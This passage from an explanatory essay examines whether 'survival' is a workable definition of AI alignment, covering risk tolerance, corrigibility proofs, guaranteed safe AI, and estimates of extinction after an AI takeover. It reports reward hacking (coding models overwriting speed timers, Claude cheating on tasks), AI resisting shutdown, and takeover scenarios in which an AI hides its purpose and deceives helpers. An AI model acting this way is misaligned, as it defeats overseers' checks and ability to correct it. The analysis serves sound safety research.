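The figure of 47,000 is hard to believe, since hardly anybody consumes even a hundred times what they need to stay alive. At a hundred times subsistence, people have 90 per cent of the highest possible utility, so they have more to gain and the tolerable risk rises to 6 per cent. The 0.28 per cent figure therefore depends on an assumption about present living standards as well as on attitudes to risk. Growiec and Prettner advise caution, because few economists have applied this kind of formula to extinction.

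The model also differs from Bostrom's in the benefits of success. The planner gains consumption, which matters less as people get richer, while Bostrom's patients gain years of life, which are all worth the same in the simplest version of the calculation. Bostrom reports that much more risk is acceptable in an earlier model by the economist Charles Jones once AI also reduces mortality, and Growiec and Prettner agree that lower mortality would strengthen the case for taking the risk.

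The planner may even choose certain extinction if it is far enough away. In the main case, the planner would accept a takeover that was sure to end humanity if the end came at least 196 years later. At *θ* = 1, the minimum is 42 years. If nobody could avert extinction after the takeover, the system would be misaligned under the survival definition from that day, but the planner would still want it. This result depends on discounting, because a planner who gave every year equal weight would never accept certain extinction.

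The planner still cares about avoiding extinction. At *θ* = 1, the planner who would take a 45 per cent risk rather than go without the technology would also give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk. People with very different tolerances can thus agree that less risk is better if the benefits stay the same, but they disagree about when to go ahead with the technology.

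### Whose tolerance counts?

They may also disagree about how large the risk is. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates from under 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to over 95 per cent, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Two people with identical values would make opposite decisions if one accepted LeCun's estimate and the other accepted Yudkowsky's.

Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that people inside an AI company may use a 10 per cent risk estimate as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. In Noetel's survey, 94 per cent of Australians wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

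People can want to avoid extinction without making it a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in the United States, presented in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. If Critch and Krueger are right that nearly everyone agrees about extinction, this agreement doesn't seem to move many people to act, though neither result shows that people think extinction is acceptable.

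A government also can't use the survival definition to decide what to do about a system with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Humanity would very probably survive such a system, so the definition would not class it as misaligned under any plausible cut-off, but many people would still refuse to let anyone switch it on.

When groups tolerate different levels of risk, the outcome depends on who decides. Suppose three groups agree on the size of the risk but would tolerate 0.28, 6 and 45 per cent. If each has a veto, they will reject any system with a risk above 0.28 per cent. If each can deploy the system alone, one of them will do so at any risk up to 45 per cent. Growiec and Prettner fear something like the second case, in which a few political leaders or company heads with unusually little fear of extinction gamble on everyone's behalf. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds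 that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

Critch and Krueger wanted to counter this by having groups with different beliefs and values oversee powerful AI together. A group willing to risk extinction to further its political agenda would then have to persuade groups that don't share the agenda but would face the same risk. They suggested, for example, letting any member of a diverse committee start a shutdown. They still wanted such a committee to be able to take "broadly agreeable risks", and they warned that adding groups can make coordination harder and leave nobody feeling responsible for a danger that concerns them all.

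## Is survival easier to specify and check than human values?

Even if governments agreed that an AI system must not cause human extinction, and on how much risk to accept, they would still have to hold the system to that decision. Someone would have to name the goal, write it precisely enough for a machine to follow, and check that the machine met it. Some of these tasks can be much harder than others. For example, lawmakers banned drunk driving long before they set a legal blood alcohol limit, and the police could not enforce a limit until they had a way to measure blood alcohol.

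### A limit instead of a ranking

Critch, in a comparison for the Future of Life Institute, likened keeping humanity alive to keeping a self-driving car on the road. The car can stay on the road without knowing where its passengers want to go, and the passengers can all want it to do so even if they disagree about the destination. Survival likewise requires only a line between acceptable and unacceptable states of the world. If there are ten possible futures, applying the survival constraint means answering ten yes-or-no questions about whether humans are alive. Ranking those futures from best to worst means choosing among 3,628,800 possible orders. Even a full ranking would not be enough for choices that involve risk, because those also depend on how much better one future is than another.

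Survival is easy to name as a goal but may be hard to specify precisely. Critch said that basic human rights and what is "basically good for humanity" seem well defined to an everyday person but are much harder to define mathematically.

A constraint against causing human extinction also doesn't specify what a system should do, and a system that does nothing satisfies it. A useful machine needs some other goal as well, which it will pursue in any way the constraint allows.

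### What a smaller target saves

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) makes a mathematical argument for giving AI systems few goals. The paper treats alignment as a communication problem among *N* agents, some human and some AI, who have *M* objectives. Each objective is a function that scores every possible state of the world between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information about which state is the real one, then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree on an objective when, with probability above 1 − *δ*, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most *ε*.

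For survival, the score could be 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected score is the probability of survival. If *ε* is 0.01, an AI system that estimates this probability at 97 per cent agrees with an engineer who estimates it at 96.5 per cent, but not with one who estimates it at 90 per cent.

Nayebi proves that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, the agents must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

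*MN*² log(1/*ε*),

however intelligent they are. Going from a hundred objectives to one cuts this minimum by a factor of a hundred. But adding agents quickly cancels the gain, because their number enters as a square. One objective shared by a hundred agents has the same minimum as a hundred objectives shared by ten. Nayebi concludes that giving a machine "all human values" is intractable and that people should settle on a small set.

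Survival is about as small as a target can be, so the result seems to favour it. However, all the agents in the model apply the same scoring function and disagree only about the state of the world. The theorem therefore measures how hard it is to agree on whether things are going well once "well" has been defined, and agents who agree can still all be wrong. If two people disagree about whether digital emulations are human, they have different scoring functions, and the model doesn't cover their dispute.

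Reducing the number of objectives also doesn't reduce the number of states, *D*. For a broad class of methods, in which no single message changes anyone's beliefs too abruptly, Nayebi proves a higher minimum, proportional to

*MN*²[*Dν* + log(1/*ε*)],

where *ν* measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. A survival target sets *M* to 1, but it may make *D* enormous. Whether a coding assistant writes good code depends mostly on the code, whereas human survival can depend on almost anything in the world.

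Rare disasters take an especially large amount of computation to cover. Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power who learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. In the worst case, if two of them differ only about something that turns up once in a million samples, they need about a million samples before they can start to resolve it. Even for two agents with one objective, shared starting beliefs and very loose standards of agreement, the upper bound on the number of steps in Nayebi's method has about 19 trillion digits. This bound applies to one very demanding method, which requires the agents to pass for perfect reasoners, so a better method might need far fewer steps. Nayebi advises concentrating on the states that matter most for safety instead of trying to cover them all. For survival, this requires knowing which states are dangerous.

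In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) chooses *corrigibility*, the property of staying open to correction and shutdown, as a small target instead of survival. Nayebi gives a system five objectives in order of priority: defer to humans, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible changes and, only then, do the task. The objectives are weighted so that no success at the task can make up for disabling the switch or lying. For a one-step version of the problem, Nayebi proves that small errors in the learned objectives raise the probability of a violation at most in proportion to the error.

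These objectives are easier to test than survival because they mostly concern what the system does next. An engineer can press the off switch today and see whether the system shuts down. But Nayebi also proves that a corrigible system can still do more harm than good, for instance if its overseers fail to stop it when they should.

### Degenerate ways to keep people alive

Suppose engineers tell a very powerful machine to make as many paperclips as possible, on condition that at least one person stays alive. The machine has no reason to leave more than one alive. If they raise the number to 10,000, it has no reason to leave 10,001, because every extra person uses materials and energy that could go into paperclips. It would probably keep the 10,000 in the smallest space that could support them, and it might sedate them so that they eat less and don't try to escape.

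The engineers could fix some of this with biology alone. One person can't continue the species, so they could require a population large and varied enough to reproduce. But a sedated population bred by machines in a warehouse would also meet that requirement. To rule this out, the engineers would have to add that people must be awake, free to move and able to make decisions. They would then have to specify how much freedom is enough, since prisoners are alive too, and this would return them to the arguments about values that a survival-based definition was supposed to avoid.

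The survival definition can still be used to classify systems. Critch and Krueger never claimed that every survivable future is good, so someone can classify the warehouse as survivable and still call it an atrocity. The problem arises when someone gives the definition to a powerful machine as an instruction, because the machine will look for the easiest way to satisfy it.

Limiting how much the machine may change would exclude the warehouse less directly. Nayebi's fourth objective works like this. The designers choose *k* side measures, *u*₁ to *u*ₖ, each between 0 and 1, and the machine pays a penalty equal to

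(1/*k*) Σ |E[*u*ᵢ if it does nothing] − E[*u*ᵢ after it acts]|.

If the side measures include the food supply, freedom of movement and the holding of elections, the machine receives a large penalty for the warehouse even though nobody anticipated it. But ending a famine also changes the food supply, so the machine is penalized for that too. Nayebi's proofs don't depend on a particular choice of measures, but somebody still has to choose them, and whether people would want to live with the machine depends on that choice.

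It is also hard to get a machine to protect people rather than the evidence that they exist. The coding models that METR tested overwrote the timer measuring their code's speed instead of making the code faster. A machine that has to keep a population count above 10,000 might likewise change the count if that were easier than protecting people.

### A constraint with no end date

The survival constraint has no end date, so small risks accumulate. If a system has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of making human survival impossible, the chance that humanity avoids this for *t* years is 0.999^*t*, or about 37 per cent for 1,000 years.

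| Risk each year | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually leads to extinction. To avoid this, the risk has to keep falling fairly fast. If it started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century, humanity would have about an 82 per cent chance of surviving the system forever.

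Failures to respect other human values accumulate too, but people can often repair them. A system that treats someone unfairly once in a thousand decisions may be tolerable if there is a good appeals process. Extinction is irreversible, so a system must satisfy a survival constraint far more reliably than it must satisfy most other values.

The missing end date also limits what anyone can prove. Nayebi shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one modified by hackers, will ever violate a safety condition. The proof relies on the *halting problem*: no program can determine, in every case, whether a given program will eventually stop. An agent could behave well while running another program in the background and do harm only when that program stops. Always predicting whether such agents will do harm would therefore require solving the halting problem.

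The difficulty largely disappears with a fixed end date, and Nayebi proves that a computer can certify safety over a limited period in a reasonable time. The impossibility result also concerns *arbitrary* agents, whereas engineers can try to build an agent whose behaviour they can prove things about, just as they build bridges whose loads they can calculate.

### Evidence without a failure

Carmakers learn a lot by crashing cars. Nobody can observe human extinction a few times and then adjust the design.

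A good record doesn't help much either. Being 95 per cent confident that a constant yearly risk is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a failure. Critch and Krueger do a similar calculation for natural disasters using Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* trials without it. Natural disasters have not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so the rule puts the chance that they will in the next century at about 1 per cent at most. For a new kind of AI system with no record, *n* is zero and the rule gives 50 per cent, which reflects only the lack of evidence.

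People could monitor oxygen levels, temperature and the food supply for warning signs. But normal readings would not show that a system was safe, because an engineered pathogen could leave them all unchanged until people started dying. Warnings also help only while there is time to act on them. Critch described a self-driving car that has learned to drive on dry roads and pulls over when it notices rain. Humanity would have no similar option after deploying an AI system it could not stop.

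The remaining source of evidence is a model of what would happen. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues set out an approach called *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

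A car heading straight for a cliff shows how this can work. Let *v* be its speed, *d* its distance from the edge and *a* the rate at which its brakes can slow it down. The specification is that the car must not go over. While the car brakes fully, the quantity

*v*² − 2*ad*

stays constant, because the two terms shrink at the same rate. If it is zero or less when braking begins, it is still zero or less if the car reaches the edge, where *d* = 0. Then *v*² can't be more than zero, so the car has stopped. This proves that the car is safe without anyone having to simulate each moment of the journey. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, 40 metres is enough.

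Similar proofs exist for systems that involve chance. Suppose someone finds a function *V* of the state of the world that is never negative, is at least 1 in every catastrophic state, and never increases on average from one step to the next. If *V* is 0.01 today, the probability of *ever* reaching a catastrophe is at most 1 per cent. A proof can therefore cover an unlimited future, but not if the true risk stays at 0.1 per cent a year, because then no such function has a value below 1.

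But these proofs are only about the model. If the road is icy and the brakes slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 100 metres to stop. The car goes over the cliff even though the proof that it stops within 40 metres is still valid for a dry road.

A world model for human survival would have to cover ecosystems, armies, economies, other AI systems, and technologies not yet invented. Nobody has "a rigorous theory of global human safety", and Critch and Krueger wrote that without one it is hard to say how much risk any particular system presents.

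### Where guaranteed safe AI stands

The best-known attempt to put the approach into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme started in 2024 by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, the original aim was to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. This would help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

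ARIA has since cancelled the programme's £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning and moved the money into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the project was meant to create. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

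The first applications are in cybersecurity, where there is good evidence that the method works. In an earlier American military programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Writing such proofs used to take too much human labour for large systems, but Ammann expects AI to change that. The current programme ends in late 2027, and its organisers hope to move on to energy grids, medical devices and scientific models of epidemics and the climate. For some scientific models, where the causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests verifying that a model is consistent rather than correct. A proof of human survival would need correct models of all these things and many others.

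Even if the proofs are automated, people still have to decide what to prove. Ammann observes that as AI takes over more of the work, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. The programme's specifications can include an upper limit on the probability of some harm, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. That is a sensible form for a survival constraint because it excludes risks that exist regardless of what the system does, such as asteroid impacts. But somebody has to choose the limit, and Ammann wants the people it affects to help choose it.

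### Yudkowsky's minimal bar

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would accept a powerful AI system that could carry out some world-changing feat of engineering with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not ask for a system that shared human values exactly, or for certainty that it would not kill everyone.

Yudkowsky's test differs from the survival definition. A system certain to kill two billion people but leave the rest able to recover would be survivable, yet it would fail his test. The test also requires the system to do engineering, so a harmless object such as a stone would fail it too. The bar is still so low that hardly anyone could call it a demand for perfect values, and Yudkowsky thought existing methods were not on course to meet even that.

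Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to train a system to pursue a particular thing in the outside world, rather than something about its own inputs and rewards. If so, it hardly matters that "keep humans alive" is simpler than "respect human values", because engineers can't reliably give a machine either goal. He also argued that the methods have to work the first time anyone uses them on a system capable of killing everybody, and that success with weaker systems may not carry over. He thought most of the difficulty lies in gaining any control over a system's goals, and that anyone who could build a system that was not almost certain to kill everyone could probably reduce the risk to under 5 per cent with only a little more effort.

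Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in 2022 that Yudkowsky was right about the first critical attempt but wrong to suggest that people could learn little from experiments and failures before it. Weaker systems fail in instructive ways, as the overwritten timer shows. How much these lessons will help depends on whether more powerful systems fail in the same ways, which nobody can fully test in advance.

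People may also be able to avoid depending entirely on one system's goals. Critch argued that people should never build prepotent AI, and that society is robust partly because it has many off switches. If something destroyed half of humanity and the other half could notice and respond, they probably would. A system that could overpower today's world might also fail against a world that had spent years strengthening its defences with the help of slightly weaker systems. ARIA's work on resilience could help build those defences, but it would not help much if the dangerous system arrived before they were ready.

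Nayebi's work on corrigibility also gives a partial answer by showing that a system can have precisely defined goals that make it accept shutdown, which some people had doubted. But the guarantee assumes that engineers can train the system to have those goals with only small errors, and Yudkowsky doubts that they can.

The survival definition makes the goal much easier to name and somewhat easier to specify, at least for people willing to count humans kept alive in a warehouse as survival, but it does little to make success easier to check. In principle, a proof that a system served human values well would also show that humanity could survive it, so proving survival alone can't be harder. In practice, people can watch how a system treats their other values every day and correct it when it goes wrong, but they can't do this with extinction because no one would be left to correct the system.

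## Would an unstoppable AI system usually be unsurvivable?

Suppose that in each of a hundred worlds, a different AI system becomes unstoppable after its makers made little effort to keep humans safe. If 98 of the systems make human survival impossible, the survival definition misses only two. If only 25 do, it misses 75 systems that nobody can stop and that may do things almost everybody hates. Whether the definition covers most dangerous systems therefore depends on whether people can usually survive after losing control of the Earth.

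Critch and Krueger expected people to die from an unstoppable AI system unless somebody had worked hard to prevent it. Critch personally went further and thought very few such systems would be survivable, but said in the Future of Life Institute interview that keeping one safe might turn out to be easy.

### The Human Fragility Argument

Critch and Krueger called their reasoning the Human Fragility Argument. It goes roughly like this:

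1. People can live only within narrow physical and chemical limits, much narrower than the limits for machines.
2. Most possible future states of the Earth lie outside those limits.
3. A prepotent system would change the whole Earth, and people could not stop or reverse the change.
4. Many such changes, if they continued for long enough, would break one of the conditions that people need.
5. So a prepotent system that nobody had tried to make safe would probably make the Earth unsurvivable.

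Humans can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. Air is 21 per cent oxygen. People start to faint when the share falls to around 10 per cent, and at around 6 per cent they die within minutes. Heat kills most easily in humid air, because sweat no longer evaporates. Scientists measure the combined effect of heat and humidity with a thermometer wrapped in damp cloth, which gives the wet-bulb temperature. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, even a healthy person resting in the shade can't shed heat and dies within hours. In laboratory tests, young adults began to overheat at about 31 °C. Machines already work outside these limits, on the seabed, in space and on Mars.

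Critch and Krueger compared an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet. Earth is the only one of the Sun's eight planets where a person could stand outdoors without equipment. Critch described the futures in which people can live as a keyhole, and said that increasing the amount of almost any chemical element on Earth would kill them.

The conclusion covers only systems that nobody has tried to make safe. Critch and Krueger thought that more and better coordinated safety work would lower the risk, but they declined to say how much would be enough. They mentioned the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that serious accidents are normal in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, but they also mentioned studies of organisations that ran hazardous operations for decades without a disaster. A prepotent system would have to avoid disaster indefinitely.

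### How hard is it to kill everyone?

The figures for oxygen and heat apply to an unprotected body. In La Rinconada, a Peruvian town 5,100 metres up, each breath contains about half as much oxygen as at sea level, and astronauts live in space, where there is no air. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people inhabit and left any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

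Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. As he explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The three researchers then tried to disprove it by examining how AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change. They asked only whether an attempt could succeed, not whether an AI system would make one. They also counted only complete extinction. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species.

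The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through disease or extreme changes to the atmosphere, though either would be immensely hard to cause. An AI system could cause extinction only if it had that objective, controlled the relevant physical systems, got people to help while hiding its purpose, and kept going after society collapsed. Vermeer wrote that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, although somebody might unintentionally build a system with all four capabilities. He did not think the risk justified stopping AI development, because people care a great deal about the benefits.

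The RAND findings are useful evidence about a system that people can still resist. Much of the difficulty of causing extinction comes from communities that would isolate themselves, monitors that would notice, and helpers who would have to be deceived. But by definition, people can no longer stop a prepotent system. The RAND team also studied deliberate attempts at extinction, whereas Critch and Krueger were mainly worried about side effects.

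The Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), objects that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI system that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. That is true, but most of the Dutch also survived the occupation. Gaining control with few deaths makes extinction possible but not necessarily likely, so the outcome depends on what the system does afterwards.

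### Random planets and trained machines

The fact that most possible states of the Earth would kill people doesn't show that most of the states an AI system would bring about would kill them. Similarly, nearly every possible arrangement of a thousand bricks is a heap, but most of the arrangements that bricklayers make are walls. Developers train an AI system on human writing, reward it for being useful to people and discard versions that behave badly, so the system isn't picked at random. Critch and Krueger acknowledged that the risk depends on the distribution from which the system is drawn, and that safety work changes the distribution.

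They also argued that although any one route to extinction is unlikely, human survival depends on so many conditions that one of them could easily fail. If there are 20 conditions, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. However, the failures probably aren't independent. A system that protects the oxygen supply because people need it will probably protect the water supply for the same reason. If the conditions either all fail or all hold, the chance of failure is only 5 per cent. The number of conditions therefore matters much less than whether the system takes any account of human survival.

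Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that training won't ensure that an unstoppable AI system leaves people alive. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a critical response, summarises their argument as follows. Developers train AI systems to follow instructions on tasks that people can grade, in situations where the systems can't cause a disaster. A much more powerful system would have options that never came up in training, such as replacing people with puppets that praise its helpfulness. It might then pursue any of a huge number of outcomes, nearly all of them incompatible with human survival.

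Yudkowsky and Soares compare their confidence to predicting that a lottery ticket won't win. People can predict that without knowing the winning number because they know that the draw is random and how many tickets there are. But with AI, people disagree about how close the outcome is to a random draw.

The critical response argues that what models learn in training may carry over to new situations much more than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evolution shaped people to leave descendants, and people then invented contraception. The response answers that most people still want children, usually their own, and that models trained to follow instructions on a narrow set of English questions also follow them in other languages and in programming. Developers might therefore gradually use systems they could trust with a year-long research task to build systems they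 could trust with a two-year one. One commenter objected that this reasoning assumes what it needs to prove. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, and cheating would be much harder to detect in AI safety research.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, replied to the book in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Carlsmith notes that AI systems train on human text, so they learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have aimed their motives at it in the same way. A system can understand honesty without being honest, but Carlsmith thinks that having the concept makes an honest motive more likely.

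Carlsmith also argues that a safe system doesn't need perfect values. Software that recognises cats can be reliable enough to use even though it misidentifies certain altered pictures that would fool no human. Likewise, a system that refuses to seize power can be safe even if its other motives are strange. But Carlsmith grants that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard would create a world with almost no value by human standards. He also considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in machines smarter than people.

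Both replies are mainly reasons to think fewer systems will become unstoppable. A system that shuts down when people tell it to is not prepotent. The systems that do become prepotent might mostly be those whose training failed, in which case we could learn little about them from good results with ordinary systems. But one of Carlsmith's remarks applies to unstoppable systems too. People resist being killed or brainwashed, and they don't fully share one another's values, but they aren't trying to wipe one another out. A machine could similarly resist shutdown without wanting everyone dead.

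Before the book appeared, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, had argued instead in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that the damage a misaligned system can do depends on its power relative to others. He compares this to North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present arsenal but is a poor outcast today. On this view, well-behaved superintelligent systems should be able to contain hostile ones if they greatly outnumber them.

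Commenters doubted that the defenders could keep up. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into five years, defenders would have to counter many lethal inventions in quick succession, and failing to counter one could be fatal. Another commenter pointed out that copies of the same system might all be misaligned for the same reason. Barak replied that he had never claimed safety was guaranteed, and that he was imagining a balance like the one between the United States and North Korea, not the United States and Russia. If Barak is right, a hostile system in such a world would not be prepotent, because people could use the other systems to stop it. He concedes that a lone superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed.

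### Would the change keep going?

A system that was indifferent to people could still leave them alive if it stopped changing the Earth soon enough. Critch and Krueger thought that many changes would compound until they became fatal. Heat from industry, for example, could build up in this way.

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 trillion watts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Suppose an unstoppable industry ran on nuclear fusion, and its energy use started at today's level and grew by 10 per cent a year. After about 91 years it would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. A body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so doubling the heat would multiply the Earth's average temperature by about 1.19, from 288 kelvin (15 °C) to about 342 kelvin (69 °C). At 2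 per cent growth, reaching that point would take about 440 years.

The growth need not continue, because the industry might move into space or the system's goals might require little energy. But the calculation shows that a system could make the Earth unsurvivable without having any goal that concerned people. The RAND team's four requirements leave out this possibility.

However, humans would not necessarily go extinct if Earth became unsurvivable. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI system's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the system would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. By his estimate, it would have to give up more to preserve the whole Earth, but probably still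 less than a billionth.

A billionth of today's world economy is a little over 100,000 dollars a year. People spend far more than that on protecting apes and monkeys, though they have destroyed much of the forest where these animals live. A system with a similarly faint concern for people might boil the oceans but keep some humans alive in a shelter. The Human Fragility Argument concerns conditions on Earth, so it needs the further premise that the system would not provide a shelter to show that people would die.

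### Estimates of extinction after a takeover

Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI systems would kill about half of all people on average and have about a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction. "Takeover" means that systems acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. "Extinction" means the takeover kills every human within 300 years, not counting people who willingly become software.

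Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, but they set out the reasoning in enough detail for others to dispute it. They consider three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| A motive to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |
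| The struggle for power, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The estimate for industrial expansion starts with an 85 per cent chance that the systems have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care a little about people themselves, and other beings who care, such as aliens they meet later, might also offer them something in return for sparing people. Greenblatt includes *acausal trade*, in which parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want because they expect the same in return.

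A small motive might still not be enough. The systems might be too impatient to accept any delay, be locked in an industrial race with one another, or never carry out such a minor task. Greenblatt puts the chance of this at 20 per cent. Given an 85 per cent chance that a small motive exists, the chance that it exists and works is about 0.85 × 0.8 = 68 per cent. Some systems might have a stronger motive, and others might not want rapid growth, which raises the figure to about 75 per cent and leaves a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity.

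The result depends heavily on the first number, the chance that the systems would care even a little. One reader who accepted the general form of the argument could not put this chance above 10 to 15 per cent, because they thought that training would hardly ever instil a real concern for people in a system that went on to take over, and that few aliens would care specifically about the loss of humans. Replacing 85 per cent with 12 per cent lowers the chance that a small motive exists and works from 68 to about 10 per cent. Extinction then becomes much more likely than not, unless one of the other possibilities saves people.

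A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* took a position close to Greenblatt's, writing that billions of deaths after a takeover were "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". These figures aren't based on measurements, and they differ mostly because people disagree about the motives of machines that don't exist yet. But they show that someone can take the danger of a takeover very seriously without thinking it would probably kill everyone.

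Most of the better-known estimates don't address this question. The public was alarmed in September 2026 when Axios reported that researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, 20 per cent or more. Those are not the odds of extinction once a takeover has happened. Even someone who gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI could believe that a takeover has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would certainly kill everyone, or that it has a 40 per cent chance and would kill everyone in a quarter of cases. The survival definition covers every takeover on the first view but only a quarter of them on the second.

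*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI did become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would otherwise do so. People can't disable a system that is already prepotent, so of these four ways, only the one that relies on the system's goals still applies. The word "survive" can also mislead, because the paper doesn't count humanity as surviving if its population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices. Its estimate of doom therefore includes futures that the survival definition would class as survivable.

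### Critch's case against building prepotent AI

Critch advises never building prepotent AI because humans are fragile. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch described the conditions that people need as settings on a set of knobs. People don't set the knobs perfectly, but they can correct their mistakes, as they still can with climate change, until they lose control of the knobs.

Critch knew many people who wanted to build a machine powerful enough to run the Earth and protect humanity from itself. Critch thought their reasoning made sense but thought the project was very dangerous, because everyone would die if the machine failed to protect humanity. Critch and Krueger asked why anyone would take that risk instead of building highly beneficial AI that people could stop.

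Critch's advice could be sound even if many unstoppable systems were survivable. If stoppable AI could provide most of the same benefits, even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be a large risk to take for the rest. The advice would be harder to follow if stoppable AI were not a lasting option, for instance because a rival was about to build an unstoppable system or because society was gradually becoming unable to do without its machines.

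The survival definition depends much more on how often unstoppable systems are fatal to humanity. With Greenblatt's numbers, humanity would survive three-quarters of takeovers by misaligned systems. On average, about 35 per cent of people would die in those cases, or almost 3 billion at today's population, and the survivors would lose control of their future. Almost any value-based definition would count the systems responsible as misaligned, but the survival definition would not.

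The Human Fragility Argument is most convincing for systems that nobody has tried to make safe, but developers will probably try at least a little. Suppose engineers give a badly aligned system a faint concern for human life, and it takes over, uses up the Earth and keeps a few million people in a shelter. Preventing extinction is a great achievement. But under the survival definition the system no longer counts as misaligned, even though hardly any of the survivors would call it aligned. Partial success at alignment could therefore cause the survival definition to exclude more of the systems that people have reason to fear.

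## What serious harms does the survival definition leave out?

Humanity could survive in futures that hardly anyone would choose, such as one in which a few million people live in a shelter on a ruined Earth. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four categories. All four refer to *technological maturity*, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels.

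| Bostrom's category | What happens | Is the prepotent system responsible misaligned under the survival definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Yes, if people could not have prevented it |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | No |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismal way that nobody can put right | No, as long as people can survive |
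| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | Only if the ruin makes survival impossible |

If a prepotent system leaves people alive but in dismal conditions they can never improve, Bostrom would call that an existential catastrophe. Under the survival definition, however, the system is not misaligned.

### Catastrophes that people survive

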